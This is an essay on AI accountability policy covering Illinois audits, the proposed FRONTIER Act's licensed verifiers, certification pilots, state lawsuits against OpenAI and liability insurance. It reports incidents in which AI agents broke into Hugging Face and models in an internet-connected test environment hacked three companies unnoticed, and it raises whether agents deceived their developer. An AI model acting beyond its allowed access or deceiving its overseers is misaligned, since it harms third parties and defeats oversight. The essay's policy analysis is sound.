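Two other provisions bear directly on developers' advice. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it can punish fraud more easily than the sincere optimism that a conflict of interest tends to produce. The law also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. These employees may know which tests the company dropped, something an auditor could miss.

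### The FRONTIER Act: judging whether the promises are enough

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would require a yearly audit much like Illinois's. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, so a company could fail even if it had kept all its promises.

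The process would run roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations.
3. The verifier has another seven days to give its opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. The developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

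If the report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, the developer can't soften it before officials read it. Officials could also demand the unredacted text and review any redaction that looked too broad. They could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

The bill's licensing rules would give verifiers a reason to be candid with the government. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction. But the bill would also make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception covers death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might persuade more organisations to do the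 work, but it would leave the licence as the main thing a careless verifier could lose.

Verifiers would also have to make what is partly a value judgement. The bill defines protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon but disagree about how much medical progress would justify that risk. The government would approve each verifier's methods in advance, so elected officials would keep some influence, but a private body chosen by the developer would apply the standard.

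The bill's supporters point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) that the public knows about recent hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic went through its own records. It found that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access some months before, and that its models had then hacked three other companies without anyone noticing at the time.

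This is good evidence that developers can be wrong about their own products without hiding anything. It is weaker evidence for a yearly audit, since an auditor who visited in the wrong month might have missed the break-ins too. Continuous monitoring would have had a better chance of catching them. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, and Hadfield helped devise the idea, so both have a stake in its adoption.

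The two laws would also treat such incidents differently. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", but loss of control of a model generally counts only if someone died or was injured. The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, unless the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

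King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill stays flexible by keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. But a verifier's recommendations may have limited force, because the section on verification sets fines for refusing access or misleading the government but none for rejecting a recommendation. Regulations could require some corrections. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

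According to BillTrack50, the federal bill US HB9925 would override state laws that impose their own duties on developers about risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If it passed, the Illinois audits might never begin. LegiScan listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Certificates that help in court

Connecticut and California tried to attract developers with legal benefits instead of compelling them. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in 2026, but the state adopted a framework for third-party auditors in separate legislation that September.

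Connecticut's certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026), the first version of the pilot was part of a wider AI bill and was meant to test whether private verifiers could ensure compliance with the state's AI and data-privacy laws. Legislators then replaced it with a similar provision in a consumer-protection law.

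Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires a public-policy institute at the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot. The institute must report by 31 January 2029 on matters such as how many companies took part and whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm. The evaluation could produce the first real evidence on whether certification works. But with at most five verifiers and a few years of data, it is more likely to detect changes in common problems than in rare disasters.

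When legal protection is the reward for certification, a victim who could have sued an uncertified developer may be unable to sue a certified one. A lenient verifier would then leave that victim worse off than having no verifier. Connecticut's partial protection reduces this danger because a court can still look at what the developer did, but it also gives companies less reason to seek certification.

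Developers that sign the EU's code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, MINT Research reports. A developer can instead refuse to sign and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The code could also influence American law. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would let a developer with its own safety protocol meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules.

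### Developers as advisers to lawmakers

A developer that advises Congress on how strictly to regulate AI has the same conflict of interest as one that advises a hospital on how closely to monitor its own software. It knows more than the legislators and gains or loses depending on what they decide.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They objected that evaluators wouldn't need a licence and that the government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which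 it called "not precise enough".

Reasonable arguments support both of the other provisions. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and a licence could exclude some of them. A court could stop an administration from using safety as a pretext to punish a company it disliked. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and only a later decision can set it aside.

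But both provisions would benefit Anthropic. A government that can't revoke evaluators' licences has less power over lenient evaluators. The developer would have most of the evidence that a model is dangerous, so officials might struggle to convince a court in time. These benefits are a reason for legislators to seek other advice on both provisions, but they don't show that Anthropic proposed them for selfish reasons. Getting other advice is harder when a developer gives its own in private. In this case, critics couldn't respond to the draft until Politico published it.

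According to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, OpenAI supported SB 315 while industry trade groups opposed it. OpenAI has also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. This support is less against its interest than it looks. Audits cost money and can uncover embarrassing faults, but OpenAI's largest rivals would face the same audits, customers might trust its products more, and a federal law could spare it from having to satisfy every state separately.

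Legislators can learn more from the specific changes a company requests than from whether it supports a bill. In Illinois, amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Clearer qualifications could improve the audits, but the confidentiality rules mostly help developers, who can restrict an auditor's note-taking under the final text.

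Legislators also delayed the audits by a year and specified that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. Both changes favour developers, though Rewind 93.5 doesn't attribute them to any company.

### How lawsuits could make advice honest

If developers had to pay for all the harm their advice caused, they would have a financial reason to get it right. Noema puts the principle simply: people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. An invented example shows what this requires. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $2 million by telling hospitals to check its program less often, and the resulting mistakes would do $10 million of harm to patients. Bad advice is unprofitable only if:

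probability of having to pay × harm > extra profit

If a developer gains $2 million by understating the need for supervision but would owe $10 million for the resulting harm, it loses $8 million if it is certain to have to pay. If the probability of having to pay is only 10%, its expected payment is $1 million, so it gains $1 million on average. A developer that cared only about money would then understate the need for supervision, and a more scrupulous one would still face pressure to do so.

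The probability is often low because the harm is hard to trace. If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who later dies, the family may not know that the hospital used a model. A rejected borrower doesn't see the fairer model that would have approved the loan. A business can more easily notice and count its losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives the example of Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer that is suing Google for $110 million. Wolf River claims that false search results cost it $24 million in sales in one year.

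Slow harm is difficult for similar reasons. By the time a pattern appears, the developer may have replaced the model several times and the managers who approved the advice may have left. When harm is rare, courts have few earlier cases to help them decide what a careful company would have done.

Some harm could also exceed what the developer is worth. A company worth $20 billion that caused $100 billion of damage could pay at most a fifth of it. Even if the company were sure to lose in court, its owners would have a reason to treat the danger as a fifth of its true size, and perhaps less if they expected a government rescue.

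Liability can also encourage developers to shift the blame by telling customers to have a professional check every output. Courts could discourage this by comparing the instructions with the developer's marketing, since a company that promises to save doctors' time can't plausibly expect them to repeat all the work.

#### The states' cases against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the complaints say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies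 for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). No court has yet decided whether the state's claims are true.

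The eight states' case is closer to the problem of self-interested advice because it is about what OpenAI told people. A parent who read that ChatGPT was safe for children might have supervised a child less. An attorney general can also present evidence from many users, which helps when no single family can show what the company knew.

The intrusion in California's case should be easier to trace to its source, because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI has published a detailed account of how its agents carried it out. The parties are more likely to dispute what OpenAI could have foreseen and which precautions were reasonable at the time.

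A lawsuit could produce unusually good evidence, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. These might show whether its staff knew of a danger, honestly misjudged it, or explained away a series of warnings. However, a settlement could keep those documents private.

Lawsuits may also make developers less candid. OpenAI's disclosures helped the public understand the break-in, but a rival that now sees OpenAI in court has a reason to publish less about its own incidents. Compulsory reporting reduces this problem because a company that stayed silent to avoid a lawsuit would be breaking the law.

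### Replacing the hired auditor with an insurer

The Institute for Law and AI's alternative to hired certifiers is compulsory liability insurance, which relies on insurers losing money if they misjudge the risk. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $500 million if a disaster happens and puts the chance at 1% a year. It charges $5 million a year to cover its expected payouts. If the true chance is 3%, it will lose an average of $10 million a year. If it exaggerates the danger too much, a rival will offer the developer a lower price.

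Insurance could also give a developer's managers a financial reason to improve safety. If the insurer charged less for a model with better safeguards, the managers could weigh the saving against the cost of the safeguards. A blog post from the Institute, also known as LawAI, adds that an insurer may have broader reasons to prevent harm than its customers do. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets no reward for protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer claims when fires don't spread.

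These advantages depend on liability law. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so it would have little reason to care about misuse if a statute protected developers from lawsuits over it, or about borrowers who never discover that a model wrongly rejected them. Policies also have limits, so an insurer that has promised at most $500 million loses the same amount from a $600 million accident as from a $60 billion one.

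#### What insurers know

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and for catastrophes caused by frontier AI there are almost none to study. Imagine that five developers have each gone four years without a catastrophe. If each has the same yearly chance p of causing one, and the years are independent, the probability of this clean record is:

(1 − p)²⁰

The probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%. The record is therefore consistent with a negligible danger, but also, barely, with a one-in-seven chance per company per year. An insurer offering $1 billion of cover couldn't tell from it whether the yearly premium should be close to nothing or nearly $140 million. Even a longer record would be of limited use, because each new model can do things that previous ones couldn't.

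Insurers have trouble with ordinary business uses of AI too. CSIS reports that they can't see which models their customers run or what for. This exposes them to *adverse selection*, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy, and to *moral hazard*, in which customers take less care once they have cover. CSIS compares AI with cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature. Even then, cyber insurers had learned to price risk but had no reliable way to verify and improve their customers' precautions.

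Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report that Tech Policy Press cites. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". If a law made insurance compulsory and nobody offered it, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to provide the cover.

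Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers first need independent verification, because they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. This claim helps their case for the FRONTIER Act, but CSIS's account of what insurers can't see supports the claim. Insurers might then need auditors too, but letting the insurer choose them would improve on the usual arrangement, since the insurer would want to hear bad news before signing the contract.

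Insurers have a weaker incentive to price very rare events accurately. An insurer that charges too little for a disaster expected once in 50 years may collect premiums for decades before it discovers the mistake. Until then it will look more efficient than its cautious competitors, and developers can choose it for its low prices, much as they might choose a lenient auditor.

#### Other ways to provide the money

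Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for the largest models, in which developers would pay a fee for each training run based roughly on how much computing power it used. The scheme would not depend on private insurers being willing to offer cover, and computing power is fairly easy to measure. But two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards, so the fee would do little to reward careful work or honest advice.

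Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make AI companies share liability for each other's catastrophic failures. The companies might then set up a mutual insurer, as many large, competing American law firms have done. Rival developers understand frontier models far better than an ordinary insurer, and would have a reason to object if one of them took too many risks. But they might also all be overconfident in the same way, and each would have to trust its competitors with information about its models.

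AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a third possibility, the *catastrophe bond*. Investors would put up money in advance, and a separate legal entity would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a regular return, but they would lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. The funds would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. However, the investors would have no better loss data than insurers, and the contract would have to define an AI catastrophe clearly enough to prevent disputes over whether one had happened.

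Private insurance is more likely to work for products that make frequent, measurable mistakes. The Michigan study showed that a single hospital can have enough sepsis cases to estimate how many a model misses. An insurer could require a local test before covering a hospital's use of such a model, and raise the premium if the hospital reduced human checks. The hospital would then have an estimate of the likely cost of less supervision from a company that would lose money if the estimate were too low. But the premium would not reflect mistakes that never led to claims, such as missed alerts that families never found out about.
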